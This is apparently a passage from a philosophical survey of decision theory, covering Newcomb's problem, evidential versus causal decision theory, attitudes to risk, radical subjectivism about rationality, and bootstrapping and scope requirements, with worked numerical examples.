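Buchak accepts that this happens but cites evidence that it isn't the whole explanation. In a 1968 study, Kenneth MacCrimmon asked people to make the choices and then say which of two prepared arguments was more logical. In one experiment, about 40% made the usual choices, but 80% preferred the argument for them. In another, which described the options less numerically, 50% preferred that argument. In a 2003 study by Adam Oliver, which used health outcomes instead of money, 14 of 38 people made the equivalent choices. Of the seven who gave reasons for both choices, two gave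 reasons like Bob's, two gave reasons like those Joyce describes, and three gave a mixture.

Seven people are too few to show how common each reason is, but their answers show that people can make the same pair of choices for different reasons. Those who chose as they did because they felt they were losing a million they already had might be embarrassed to learn this, but those who reasoned like Bob probably would not be. Buchak also points to studies in which people kept to their Allais choices after hearing the case against them, but did not defend violations of transitivity in the same way. Buchak takes this as a reason to count sensitivity to risk as part of rational choice. It is a good reason if a theory of rationality should fit what people endorse on reflection, but those who think most people reason badly about probability will not accept it.

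### Newcomb's problem

Expected utility theorists disagree among themselves about a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You can take only the opaque box or both boxes. Yesterday, someone who predicts such choices with 99% accuracy predicted yours. They put $1 million in the opaque box if they expected you to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

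In evidential decision theory, you weight each outcome by its probability given that you choose the act. Taking only one box is strong evidence that the million is there. If utility is proportional to money,

- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000;
- two boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000.

In causal decision theory, you weight each outcome by the probability of circumstances that your act cannot affect. The million is already in the box or not, so its probability is the same for both acts. If that probability is *q*, taking one box is worth $1,000,000*q* and taking both is worth $1,000,000*q* + $1,000. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000 whatever is inside. Evidentialists maximise Σ P(K | A) × u(A and K), and causalists maximise Σ P(K) × u(A and K), where A is the act and K runs over the possible circumstances.

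The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives another argument for taking both boxes. Suppose a friend has seen inside the opaque box and can signal which choice would get you more money. Whether the box is empty or full, your friend will signal that you should take both, because that gets you $1,000 more than taking the opaque box alone. You know what the advice will be without seeing the signal, and it seems odd to ignore it.

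Causalists also point to cases in which evidential reasoning seems to amount to avoiding bad news. In one example, smoking does not cause cancer, but a gene causes both. Smoking adds 1 unit of utility and cancer removes 10. If the chance of cancer is 80% given that you smoke and 20% given that you don't, the evidential value of smoking is −7 and that of not smoking is −2. Yet not smoking would do nothing to prevent cancer. Evidentialists reply that the gene works by producing a desire to smoke. Once you have noticed the desire, acting on it gives you no further evidence about your genes, so you may as well smoke.

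This dispute creates a problem for moderate subjectivists too. Both sides maximise expected utility with the same utilities and information, yet they make opposite choices. So "maximise expected utility" does not specify a single rule for everybody.

### Why aren't you rich?

Evidentialists have an argument that seems to avoid all this theory. People who take one box usually leave with a million, and people who take both, as causalists recommend, usually leave with a thousand, which evidentialists count against causalism.

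In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells answers with a variation in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, always takes one box, and Green, who has green eyes, always takes both. Blue gets much richer, but only because the observer favours blue eyes, and Blue would have got $1,000 more each time by taking both. Wells thinks that Newcomb's predictor likewise favours one kind of person, and that wealth is evidence of rationality only when everyone has the same opportunities.

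Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, defends judging decision theories by their success, but asks what we are measuring the success of. A pharmacologist tests a drug by varying the treatment and holding everything else fixed. If we vary the act and hold the contents of the boxes fixed, taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more. If we vary the decision theory that people use, and let the predictor respond to it, people whose theory recommends taking one box earn far more. Greene thinks the dispute is really about which of these experiments to run.

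Greene prefers to test theories because, other things being equal, it seems odd for a person's rationality to hold them back. Thomas Schelling made a related point about a game in which two people win a prize if they both name the same side of a coin. Game theorists who reason from first principles can only recommend picking at random, which works half the time. But most people say "heads" and do much better. Schelling concluded that the rule that works best is rational because it works best.

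Not every correlation between a choice and success counts in this test. Adopting a different theory would not turn Green's eyes blue or remove a gene, so Green should still take both boxes and the smoker should still smoke. Greene also excludes cases in which someone rewards or punishes people simply for holding a theory, so a demon who killed all causal decision theorists would not refute causal decision theory.

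However, the test counts against evidential theory too. If both boxes are transparent, an evidentialist who can see the million learns nothing more about it by choosing, and so takes both. The predictor will usually have foreseen this and left out the million. To get the million reliably, people need a theory on which they leave the $1,000 even though they can see it.

It is hard to find a theory that always passes this test. Edward McClennen's "resolute choosers" stick to the best plan they have made, but this doesn't help people who learn of the prediction only after it has been made. Christopher Meacham's theory tells people to act as they would have committed to acting before they had any evidence. Greene objects that a causal version of this theory depends on how likely people would then have thought it was that the prediction was still in the future, and it is hard to see what that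 probability could be. The test is also limited because a person's decision theory could not have affected a prediction made before they were born. Greene says that in such cases we are testing whatever produced the person.

### A case that favours causalists

Wells offers a case in which everyone has the same opportunities and evidentialists still do worse. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying looks absurd, since it doesn't change what is in the box.

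A predictor who knows what is in the box then predicts whether you will pay for it, and sets a light as follows.

| | Predicts you will take it free | Predicts you will pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque | On | On or off, by a coin toss |
| Bill | On or off, by a coin toss | Off |

You may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. This example assumes a perfect predictor. If the light is on, an evidentialist reasons that paying for the box would mean it certainly contains the cheque, for a gain of $3,000. Taking it free would mean only a two-thirds chance of the cheque, worth about $2,667 on average, so the evidentialist pays for the box. If the light is off, taking the box free would mean a certain loss of $4,000, while paying for it would mean an average loss of about $3,667, so the evidentialist pays for it in this case too.

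Before seeing the light, however, an evidentialist expects to gain $1,000 on average by taking the box for free and to lose $2,000 on average by paying $3,000 for it. The evidentialist knows they would pay the $3,000 after seeing either signal, so they pay $2,000 not to look, then take the box for free, and lose $1,000 on average overall. A causalist looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever it shows, and gains $1,000 on average.

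An evidentialist could do as well as a causalist by committing in advance to look and then take the box for free. Some philosophers conclude that evidentialists do worse because they can't make commitments, not because their theory is bad. Wells replies that causalists in this case can't make commitments either, so this inability can't explain why they do better.

This is a strong argument against evidential theory because the evidentialist can foresee the loss and envies the causalist's way of choosing, not just the causalist's luck. But the comparison is not completely neutral, because Wells counts people as having equal opportunities when the facts that their acts do not causally affect are equally good for them. An evidentialist who thinks causation is irrelevant to rational choice can ask why this kind of equality should matter. Wells's case and Newcomb's problem also reward different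 theories, so which theory we expect to win more overall depends on how often we expect to meet each kind of case.

### Choosing a rule for choosing rules

In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) consider four possible meanings of "winning" and find that none of them settles which norms to adopt.

If winning means never doing something that is certain to turn out worse than an alternative, people with very different rules can all win. If it means doing well in the long run, as a person can by trying many methods and keeping the best, it requires unlimited attempts, and some mistakes are irreversible. Winning might also mean using methods that have worked before, but a good record matters only if the same causes are still at work. Trusting one's gut, for example, may work for judging character and fail for picking stocks. If we justify our beliefs about those causes by the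 record of our earlier beliefs, we have to ask why that record is a good guide. Finally, people sometimes reject a rule because it recommends something that seems clearly wrong. That may be sensible, but it relies on a judgement about the act, not on a measure of success.

The same difficulty arises for someone who is unsure which decision theory is right. Suppose you face Newcomb's problem with a credence of 10% in evidential theory and 90% in causal theory. You could weight the stakes under each theory by your credence in it. Evidentialists think one box is better by $979,000, and causalists think two boxes are better by $1,000. The weighted stakes are $97,900 and $900, so you would take one box, as you would whenever your credence in evidential theory is above about 0.1%. Alternatively, you could follow the theory you think more likely and take both boxes. You need another rule to decide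 between these policies, and someone may dispute that rule too.

The regress might end if exactly one rule recommended itself. In Wells's case, an evidentialist who could arrange to follow causal theory would do so, which Wells counts as a further defect in evidential theory. But causalists have a similar problem, because if they could turn themselves into one-boxers before Newcomb's predictor acts, they should, since this would lead the predictor to put the million in the box.

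Rules for handling risk have the opposite problem, because too many of them lead people to keep the rule they already use. In the earlier choice between $400 and a 50% chance of $1,000, people who look only at the worst result will also judge rules by their worst result, so they will keep their own, which guarantees them $400. People who maximise expected utility, and value money in proportion to its amount, will keep theirs because it leads them to take the chance of $1,000.

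Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that we must rely on some principles, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses, that we accept for reasons other than their success. They allow that "in some sense, probably, anything goes", but think we can still reflect on which principles we find most compelling, as we do in ethics.

Radical subjectivists will welcome this, since the principles a person finds compelling on reflection are a good candidate for that person's own standard. But objectivists can also end the regress, because a rule might be correct even if no further rule supports it, as with the Tortoise. So the regress leaves open whether the rule where a person stops is correct *because* that person accepts it.

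### Three explanations of the deadlock

One explanation is that one side in each dispute is mistaken. The length of the disputes is not strong evidence against this, as the example of the continents showed. The best evidence for it would be an argument that led informed people to abandon their position because they saw an error in it, as Savage did, especially if most people reacted as he did and the change went mainly in one direction. The studies that Buchak cites suggest that this does not happen for risk. Wells's case could be such an argument for Newcomb's problem, if evidentialists came to agree that paying to avoid the light is a mistake.

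Rationality may instead permit several rules. This is plausible for risk. Someone who would join the start-up can understand why another person takes the stable job without thinking that person has miscalculated. We would have more reason to accept this explanation if people on each side still saw the other's choice as reasonable after hearing all the arguments, while agreeing that certain other rules were unacceptable. The explanation fits Newcomb's problem less well, because few causalists or evidentialists regard their disagreement as a difference of temperament. Causalists think that evidentialists confuse evidence with causes, while evidentialists think that causalists needlessly give up a million dollars.

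Radical subjectivists hold that whether a person's choice is rational depends on that person's own standard. If maximising expected utility was already Savage's standard, they would judge his first choices irrational, but the same choices rational for Bob. Someone who thinks that several rules are permitted, including Buchak's, would judge Savage's first choices consistent with a rational attitude to risk.

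The two views also differ about rules that nobody in these disputes defends. Suppose someone wants money, understands percentages, and prefers a 10% chance of $1 million to an 11% chance of the same prize. Every rule we have considered for handling risk counts the 11% chance as at least as good, and most count it as better. A radical subjectivist must say that this person is rational if their own standard favours the smaller chance. Radical subjectivism would gain support if we met such people and came to see their choices as reasonable once we knew their standards. As things are, we would probably suspect that this person did not want the money or had misunderstood the percentages.

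## Whether an agent can be irrational by its own standards

Radical subjectivism implies that someone can rationally prefer a 10% chance of a prize to an 11% chance of the same prize. Critics object that the view would count any choice as rational, because people who set their own standards can set them to permit whatever they do. Calling an act rational would then mean only that someone did it.

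*The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (Hubin, 2001) illustrates a similar worry about Hume's followers with a king from Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*. The king cannot bear disobedience. He forbids the prince to yawn, but when he learns that the prince can't help it, he orders him to yawn. This frightens the prince too much to yawn, so the king orders him to yawn sometimes and sometimes not. The king will even command the sun to set, but only at about twenty to eight that evening, when it sets. Nobody disobeys him because he orders only what would have happened anyway.

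If people's choices define their preferences, as some economists hold, people can never fail to choose what they prefer, and a theory of rational choice based on those preferences is empty. Hubin imagines Arnold, who pays a dollar to sit in a Jacuzzi, another for the sauna, another for the swimming pool, and a fourth to return to the Jacuzzi. Arnold is not irrational, since he wanted some time in each. But behaviour alone doesn't distinguish him from a tenant who pays for a series of flat swaps that ends back at the first flat, since the tenant may also have wanted a short stay in each. Hubin blames the definition of preference, not the idea that rationality depends on preferences. Radical subjectivists should likewise avoid defining a person's standard by that person's choices.

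The philosopher Christine Korsgaard holds that a principle cannot guide people if they cannot violate it. Hubin thinks this is slightly too strong. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, an experimenter told people to give electric shocks to a stranger, who was an actor and received none. Someone who refused because it is wrong to harm the innocent was following a rule, even though they could not have broken it by pressing any button in the room. The king's orders are empty because he fits them to the behaviour he expects. Radical subjectivism avoids this problem if people's standards do not simply adjust to whatever they are doing. Whether standards adjust in this way depends on what makes a standard someone's own.

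### Three readings and one cigarette

Suppose Nadia resolves on Sunday to stop smoking. At a party on Wednesday, a friend offers her a cigarette. She remembers her resolution, thinks for a minute that one cigarette is fine, and smokes it. By the time she gets home, she thinks it was a mistake.

Her own standard could be what she approves of as she acts, what she is stably disposed to approve of, or what she would approve of after reflection. Suppose she usually disapproves of smoking and would disapprove of it after reflection. The three readings then imply the following verdicts on this cigarette and some variations.

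| What Nadia does | Approval at the moment | Stable disposition | Approval after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes, thinking for a minute that it is fine | Rational | Irrational | Irrational |
| Smokes while thinking she shouldn't | Irrational | Irrational | Irrational |
| Sets a weekly limit and adds up wrongly | Unclear | Irrational | Irrational |
| Smokes because she forgot her resolution | Rational | Irrational | Irrational |
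| Keeps a different resolution that she would reject if she thought about it | Rational | Rational | Irrational |

The momentary reading allows for some weakness of will, or akrasia, because people sometimes do what they think, even at the time, they should not. But often a person's judgement changes as their resolve weakens, as Nadia's did, and on this reading they have then done nothing irrational. When she later regrets the cigarette, she is judging it by a standard she did not have when she smoked it.

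Miscalculation is harder to classify. Suppose Nadia allows herself ten cigarettes a week. She remembers smoking three on Monday, four on Tuesday and three today, miscounts the total as nine, and lights another. She approves of both the limit and the cigarette that breaks it. She has made a mistake if her standard is the rule she approves of, but not if it is the particular act she approves of. Defenders of the momentary reading should therefore say that the standard is the rule, or they will be in the king's position.

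On the stable reading, Nadia still has her standard on Wednesday even though she isn't acting on it, just as people still know how to add when they get a sum wrong. This helps explain how Sunday's resolution can apply to Wednesday's choice, since she may still have the disposition behind it. Forgetting the resolution doesn't remove the disposition, though "irrational" may be a harsh word for someone who forgets. But if Nadia mistakes the cigarette for a herbal one that her standard allows, a subjectivist can judge her by what she believes the situation to be and conclude that she has done nothing irrational.

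In *Responses*, Broome (2016) explains how a person can break a rule that depends on their own dispositions. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the problem that if I follow a rule as I interpret it, and my interpretation depends on what seems right to me, then whatever seems right *is* right, and I am not following a rule at all. Broome considers someone adding up a long column of numbers. The answer seems right, but they know they may have made a mistake, so they add the column again. By their own rule, the right answer is the one they would get most often if they repeated the sum, and any single attempt can differ from it. Broome calls the tendency to reach that answer a "steady disposition".

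However, this makes habitual lapses hard to identify. A pupil who always answers 1,004 when asked for 1,000 + 2 is following a rule other than addition. Suppose Nadia thinks smoking is fine whenever someone offers her a cigarette. We could say that her rule is never to smoke and that she keeps breaking it, or that her rule is to smoke only when someone offers. If we asked her about smoking once in each of her 112 waking hours in a week, she might condemn it 105 times, or about 94% of the time, and approve of it the other seven times, which are the only times anyone is offering her a cigarette.

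To decide which occasions count, the subjectivist can look at how Nadia treats the seven exceptions. If she avoids parties and asks her friends not to offer her cigarettes, she is trying to protect herself from the judgements she makes on those occasions, which suggests that they don't express her standard. If she does nothing of the kind and never regrets a cigarette, she probably has the more lenient rule, and we would be applying our own standard if we called her weak-willed.

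The reflective reading fits the way people talk about lapses, and Gilboa's embarrassment test is a version of it. This reading also allows that the resolution, rather than the lapse, may have been the mistake. For example, someone who has sworn off every pleasure, and steadily approves of this, might on reflection be glad to break the vow.

But the reflective reading needs to specify what counts as reflection. Nadia could sit down at breakfast after a good night's sleep and think about smoking, or she could think just as hard at the party about how short life is. If she would reach different conclusions, a theory that counts only the breakfast one assumes that calm people judge better. Theories that require her to know all the facts, or to care equally about every part of her future, assume still more. The last requirement would make Parfit's man, who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays,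 irrational however carefully he had thought about it. Broome remarks that a cool hour and a good night's sleep help us think, but that rationality does not require them. If he is right, we can't justify preferring the breakfast judgement on the grounds that rationality requires calm.

The subjectivist can let Nadia decide what counts as good reflection. If she trusts her breakfast judgements more, even at the party, this brings in no outside standard. But she may trust each judgement while she is making it, and then the subjectivist must ask which one she trusts more steadily. So the reflective reading either brings in an outside standard or relies on a stable disposition, which makes the stable reading the better choice for a radical subjectivist.

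### Whether the view applies to itself

In *How Objective is Rationality?*, Chappell (2005) argues that defining rationality as following the rules one accepts is far too weak. Suppose Nadia accepts a rule against smoking and breaks it, but rejects the "meta-rule" that it is irrational to break a rule one accepts. If she is still irrational, the meta-rule applies to her even though she rejects it, so there is at least one universal norm. If the meta-rule applies only to people who accept it, she can escape all criticism by rejecting it.

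In the second case, Chappell thinks, the view soon becomes absurd. The subjectivist says that the meta-rule applies only to those who accept it. If this restriction applies to everyone, the subjectivist has made a universal claim after all. If it applies only to those who accept the restriction, we can ask whether that further restriction applies to everyone, and so on, and the subjectivist never reaches a definite claim about who is irrational.

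Subjectivists should admit that they are making a universal claim, but deny that it is a standard of choice. An act is legal in a country if and only if that country's law permits it. This is true of every country without being a law in any of them, and someone who breaks the local law does not break a second law as well. Similarly, "an act is rational for a person if and only if that person's standard permits it" specifies what makes acts rational without recommending any. If Nadia's only standard were to do whatever her standard permits, it would not help her decide about the cigarette, because we could consistently suppose either that it permits smoking or that it forbids it.

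With this reply, the subjectivist can no longer say that *everything* about rationality depends on the person's outlook. An objectivist will ask why the subjectivist's claim can hold for people who reject it when "maximise expected utility" cannot. The difference between a definition and a piece of advice only partly answers this question, so the subjectivist also needs the earlier premise that a standard has no authority over people who could not come to accept it.

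Subjectivists can also question whether Nadia could accept a rule while rejecting the meta-rule. If she feels no regret when she smokes, sees no need for an excuse and makes no effort to do better, it is hard to see how she has a rule against smoking. If she does treat smoking as a mistake, she has a standard that she sometimes violates, even if she rejects the meta-rule in philosophical discussion. This reply works only if having a standard involves more than claiming to have it, as Carroll's story of the Tortoise also suggests.

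Chappell also objects that someone who rejects all the rules of logic and reasoning is irrational, whether or not they admit it. Chappell makes an exception for principled dissenters such as the philosopher Graham Priest, who holds that the sentence "this sentence is false" is both true and false. Even if Priest is mistaken, Chappell does not think he is irrational, because he has reasons for his view. On Chappell's own view, people are rational if they act on the reasons that the evidence indicates are best, and failing to notice those reasons is no excuse.

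This separates Priest from someone who gives up logic on a whim, but it depends on a theory of what the evidence supports. A radical subjectivist will want to make that theory relative to the person too. A better answer for the subjectivist is that someone who followed no rules of reasoning might have no standard at all, and might not be choosing or acting in the ordinary sense.

### A standard that contradicts itself

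Suppose Omar announces the standard "an act is rational exactly when my standard forbids it". According to radical subjectivism, it is rational for Omar to accept a cigarette if and only if his standard permits it. But his standard permits the cigarette exactly when it forbids it. If every act is either permitted or forbidden, and none is both, then

permitted ⇔ forbidden ⇔ not permitted,

which is a contradiction.

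The best reply is that Omar has not described a possible standard. Bertrand Russell discussed a village barber who shaves all and only the men who do not shave themselves. If he shaves himself then he doesn't, and if he doesn't then he does. We conclude that there is no such barber, not that the idea of a barber is faulty. Omar will still accept some cigarettes, refuse others and regret some of these choices, and his real standard, if he has one, lies in these dispositions.

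We could instead say that Omar's standard neither permits nor forbids anything. This avoids the contradiction, but it also means that nothing he does is rational, because his standard permits nothing. More plausibly, he is wrong about what his standard is.

The first reply rules out a standard on logical grounds, even if the person doesn't accept the logic. If Omar agreed with Priest that some contradictions are true, he might accept that smoking is both permitted and forbidden. Most subjectivists would probably rather restrict what counts as a standard than accept that conclusion. But the restriction excludes very little. "Choose the act with the lowest expected utility" is perverse but consistent, so a radical subjectivist must allow that someone could have it as their standard.

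### Whether deciding can make a foolish act rational

People also seem able to change what is rational for them by making a decision. In an example from the philosopher Howard Sobel, someone offers you a nickel if you now intend to hand over a red pencil in five minutes. You get the nickel immediately and keep it whether or not you hand over the pencil. Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, argues that a rational person could form this intention. Handing over the pencil would otherwise be a slight bother with no benefit, but rational people do not intend to do irrational things, so forming the intention must make it rational. In a more ordinary case, if you agree to mow someone's lawn for ten weeks in return for $30 now, we would not usually call you irrational for then mowing it.

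Cullity (2008), in *Decisions, Reasons and Rationality*, shows what is wrong with explaining this by saying that a decision gives us a new reason. Suppose a doctor convinces me that a drug will cure me, when in fact it will kill me. If reasons depend on the facts, my belief that I have a reason to take the drug is false. But if deciding to take it gave me a reason to do so, my false belief would become true because I had acted on it.

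One might answer that the danger outweighs the new reason. Cullity then imagines the drug being less and less harmful, until it causes only mild irritation. Eventually the reason against taking it is weaker than the reason the decision supplies. I should not have taken the drug before I decided to, but now I should, just because I made the wrong decision. Philosophers call this "bootstrapping". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives a more alarming example, adapted from Stephen Darwall. Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes this requires using a cleaver. If intentions create reasons, Jo has a reason to use one.

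Decisions can affect our reasons in other ways. Cullity imagines choosing between holidays in Melbourne and Tasmania when neither is better. After I decide on Tasmania, I have a reason to accept a map of Tasmania and no reason to accept one of Melbourne. The decision has not added a reason to visit Tasmania, but I no longer have sufficient reason to visit Melbourne, since I can't sensibly do both. A group may also have a reason to carry out a bad decision that its members reached fairly, but this reason comes from fairness.

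Philosophers disagree about whether intending an end gives us a reason to take the means. Brunero reports in *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection* that Schroeder and Korsgaard think it does, that Scanlon and Chang think it does only when our other reasons leave more than one option open, and that Bratman and Broome reject both views. Piller (2013) argues in *The Bootstrapping Objection* that every version of the objection fails.

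### Wide and narrow scope

If decisions do not give us reasons, we need another explanation of why it seems irrational not to carry them out. Cullity imagines deciding to go to a concert on Sunday, despite believing he has decisive reason to stay home and prepare for a meeting. He is then too lazy to book a ticket before the concert sells out. He has been irrational twice, first by deciding against his own judgement and then by not following through, even though he never thought he had sufficient reason to go.

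The requirement to take the means to one's ends has two possible forms:

- **Narrow scope:** if you intend an end and believe that some means is necessary, rationality requires you to intend the means.
- **Wide scope:** rationality requires that (if you intend an end and believe that some means is necessary, you intend the means).

Under the narrow-scope requirement, Cullity must intend to book a ticket. The wide-scope requirement forbids only the combination of intending to go to the concert, believing he needs to book and not intending to book. He can satisfy it by intending to book, by no longer intending to go or by no longer believing he needs to book.

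Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, defends the wide-scope form, with the added condition that the person believes the means will not come about unless they now intend it. For example, the Queen may intend to catch a morning plane and know that she must be awake at six to do so, but she need not intend to be awake then if she will be up anyway to feed the corgis.

The wide-scope form avoids bootstrapping because you can have a reason to either drop the end or take the means without having a reason to take the means. Broome gives the example of a reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon. You could avoid hunger by eating the lunch in front of you or by killing yourself, but your reason to avoid hunger gives you no reason to kill yourself. Broome leaves open whether we always have a reason to do what rationality requires.

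Cullity gives a case in which we seem to have a reason to be irrational. A billionaire will pay you $1 million to intend, until midnight, to drink an unpleasant but non-lethal toxin. You can take a pill that makes you intend to drink the toxin and believe that you must pick up the bottle to do so, but leaves you with no intention to pick it up. You would then be irrational until midnight, and the $1 million would give you an excellent reason to be.

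Radical subjectivism can also take a wide-scope form, in which rationality requires that (if your standard forbids an act, you do not do it). Nadia could satisfy this requirement by refusing the cigarette or by changing her standard. But many objectivists could accept it too, because it demands only coherence between people's standards and their acts. Radical subjectivism also claims that acts are rational when the person's standard permits them, and the arguments for wide-scope requirements do not support that claim.

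The further claim allows a kind of bootstrapping. Suppose someone's standard is to carry out whatever they decide, and they decide to take the drug that causes mild irritation. For a radical subjectivist, the decision makes taking the drug rational. The subjectivist can reply that the decision does not create a *reason* to take it, and that it has this effect only because the person already had the standard. But on the momentary reading, someone could adopt the standard and make the decision at the same moment, and any foolish act would be rational for anyone who approved of it. Avoiding this result is another advantage of the stable reading.

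### Kolodny and the force of "irrational"

The wide-scope requirement may allow too many ways of becoming coherent. Suppose Nadia believes she has decisive reason to refuse the cigarette but intends to smoke it. She could make her attitudes coherent by persuading herself that the reason is not so strong, but this looks like an excuse. Kolodny (2007), in *State or process requirements?*, suspects that his long dispute with Broome stems from a difference between requirements on states and requirements on processes. Broome's requirements govern the combinations of attitudes people have, while Kolodny's govern how people move from some attitudes to others. A rule about processes can require Nadia to change her intention to fit her belief about her reasons, and not the other way round.

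Kolodny also denies that we have a general reason to be rational. He argues, in what he calls the Transparency Account, that the pressure to be rational comes from the reasons we believe we have. If Nadia believes she has a decisive reason to refuse the cigarette, it seems to her that she has one. When we call her irrational, we draw her attention to this apparent reason. Her belief doesn't create the reason, and if the belief is false, there may be no such reason.

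This view is close to radical subjectivism because it judges people from their own point of view, but it still requires everyone to respond to their beliefs about reasons. Chappell still thinks it is too subjective, because people who arbitrarily stopped believing in rational requirements would see themselves as having no reasons, and so could never be irrational. That doesn't follow, since people can doubt that there are requirements of rationality and still believe that an approaching bus is a reason to get off the road. But the objection does seem to apply to someone with no beliefs about reasons at all.

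The concert is a harder case for Kolodny. Cullity could believe he has no reason to go, and so no reason to book a ticket. His laziness would then not conflict with any reason he thinks he has, yet he seems to have failed at something. Scanlon holds that adopting a goal involves seeing the means to it as worth taking. Cullity finds this unconvincing, because people can work out how to achieve an end they think is worthless. A radical subjectivist can say that Cullity was irrational if his own standard was to carry out his decisions. Otherwise he was not irrational, and was just lucky that his laziness kept him from a concert he saw no reason to attend.

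Cullity himself argues that we call people irrational to support dispositions that are generally important for thinking about reasons, including the disposition to follow through on decisions. Similarly, footballers have good reason to call a miskick clumsy even if it scores, because they want players to develop the skill. We can therefore criticise Cullity for failing to book a ticket, even though this left him free to prepare for the meeting. On this account, Nadia cannot escape criticism by ceasing to care about keeping resolutions, because the standard depends on which dispositions we collectively have reason to encourage.

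## What acting and having reasons already require

Nadia can stop caring about her resolutions, but she may not be able to give up every requirement of rationality and still count as choosing anything. Several philosophers argue that some requirements apply to anyone who has beliefs and desires, or who acts. If they are right, a person's outlook cannot determine their whole standard of rational choice, because they must already meet part of that standard to have an outlook.

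### Making sense of what people do

Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, imagines someone choosing between three houses that rent for $1,000, $800 and $600 a month. The renter prefers the large house to the medium one, and the medium one to the small one, because in each case the larger house costs only $200 more. But the renter prefers the small house to the large one, because $400 is too big a difference. When Davidson objects that these preferences form a circle, the renter replies, "those are your standards of rationality, not mine". The renter would take the large house if all three were available, and prefers the small one to it only when the medium one is not.

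A radical subjectivist would say the same. Davidson admits it is hard to explain what is wrong with this answer, and that a Dutch book argument against the renter needs many questionable assumptions. He concludes he should never have asked the renter to accept the principles of decision theory, because everyone who has beliefs and desires already follows them most of the time. People who violate them violate their own standards.

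His reason is that a mental state must have some connections to actions or other mental states to be a belief or a desire. For example, a belief that it is about to rain tends to make people who want to stay dry take an umbrella, and it tends to go with other beliefs, such as that the washing on the line will get wet. A state with no connections of this kind would not be a belief about rain.

Suppose Ines leaves home with an umbrella. She may want to stay dry and think it will rain, or she may want to get wet and think that umbrellas attract rain. We normally decide between such explanations by looking at what else she does, such as whether she shelters under awnings. But suppose she shuts the umbrella when the rain starts, opens it in her kitchen, wanders in and out of shelter, and says "it's raining" as often in sunshine as in a storm. We could invent a new belief and desire for each thing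 she does, but these would not help us predict what she does next, and a different set would fit just as well.

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) explains why this is more than a lack of evidence. He imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves and what light and sound reach him, and asks how these facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. Under Lewis's principle of charity, Karl should have roughly the beliefs and desires we would have had with his evidence and training. Under the rationalization principle, these should give Karl good reasons for what he does, ideally by making it the act with the highest expected utility. Attitudes count as Karl's only if they "more or less" conform to such principles. If no set of attitudes fits Ines even roughly, she has no beliefs or desires for us to discover.

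People who think attitudes are psychological states in their own right may resist this. In Meacham and Weisberg's example, Holmes takes on Moriarty's attitudes but keeps his own preferences, which would be impossible if attitudes always had to fit preferences closely. But we can follow the example because both men made sense beforehand. If nothing Holmes did had ever made sense, it would be much harder to say what he believed.

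### How much coherence this takes

Davidson says there is no definite list of basic principles that everyone must follow. We can understand odd behaviour against a background of ordinary behaviour, and different backgrounds make different oddities intelligible. The more oddities there are, the less clear it is what the person believes or wants.

The renter is nowhere near that point. We know what the renter prefers and why, and can predict which house the renter will take from any selection. So transitivity does not seem to be a condition of having preferences. The other axioms do not seem to be conditions either, since many of Herweg and colleagues' subjects intentionally violated at least one and were still intelligible. Davidson also thinks nobody can accept a contradiction while seeing that it is one, though people can hold two contradictory beliefs if they keep them apart. But Graham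 Priest says he accepts some contradictions, and his readers can understand him because he reasons about most other things as they do.

Lewis expects people's choices to fit expected utility theory, which he regards as an orderly statement of common sense. But an interpreter can use other rules. Suppose Bob will pay at most $25 for a ticket that pays $100 if a coin lands heads. We could explain this by saying that he thinks heads is unlikely, that each extra dollar matters less to him than the one before, or that he gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

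| Explanation | Price of $100 if heads | Price of $100 if tails | Price of $100 if heads, $50 if tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence of 0.25 in heads | $25 | $75 | $62.50 |
| Fair coin, utility is the square root of the amount | $25 | $25 | $72.86 |
| Fair coin, Buchak's theory with r(p) = p² | $25 | $25 | $62.50 |

Bob's prices for the other two tickets show which of these explanations is right. An interpreter has to assume that some rule connects Bob's attitudes to his choices, but can learn from the choices which rule it is.

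Ramsey's method of measuring credences doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that people maximise expected utility. If Bob values money in proportion to its amount and is indifferent between $25 and the ticket for heads, the method gives him a credence of 25/100 in heads. This is wrong if he is cautious and thinks the coin is fair. In *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, Neth (2023) instead compares bets on different events with the same prizes. If Bob is indifferent between winning $100 on heads and winning $100 on tails, he thinks that heads and tails are equally likely.

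We can get numbers from such comparisons by using a lottery whose tickets all seem equally likely to win. Suppose Ann would rather bet on rain than on any three tickets out of ten, but would rather bet on any four tickets than on rain. Then her credence in rain is between 0.3 and 0.4. A lottery with a hundred tickets might narrow this to between 0.34 and 0.35. In a lottery with n tickets, let k be the largest number of tickets that she thinks no more likely to include the winner than it is to rain. Her credence in rain is the limit of k/n as n grows.

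Neth proves that this procedure yields a unique probability function for anyone whose preferences satisfy six axioms. The axioms cover only simple bets with two possible outcomes, so they allow the Allais choices. They also allow people to find most options incomparable, such as careers as a doctor and a rock star. They even allow choices that almost every decision theorist condemns. Neth cites an experiment with these two lotteries:

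- a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96;
- a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96.

Most people chose the second option, although the first offers at least as good a chance of reaching any given amount, and a better chance of reaching $96. They probably used a rule of thumb, but that is no reason to deny that they had credences.

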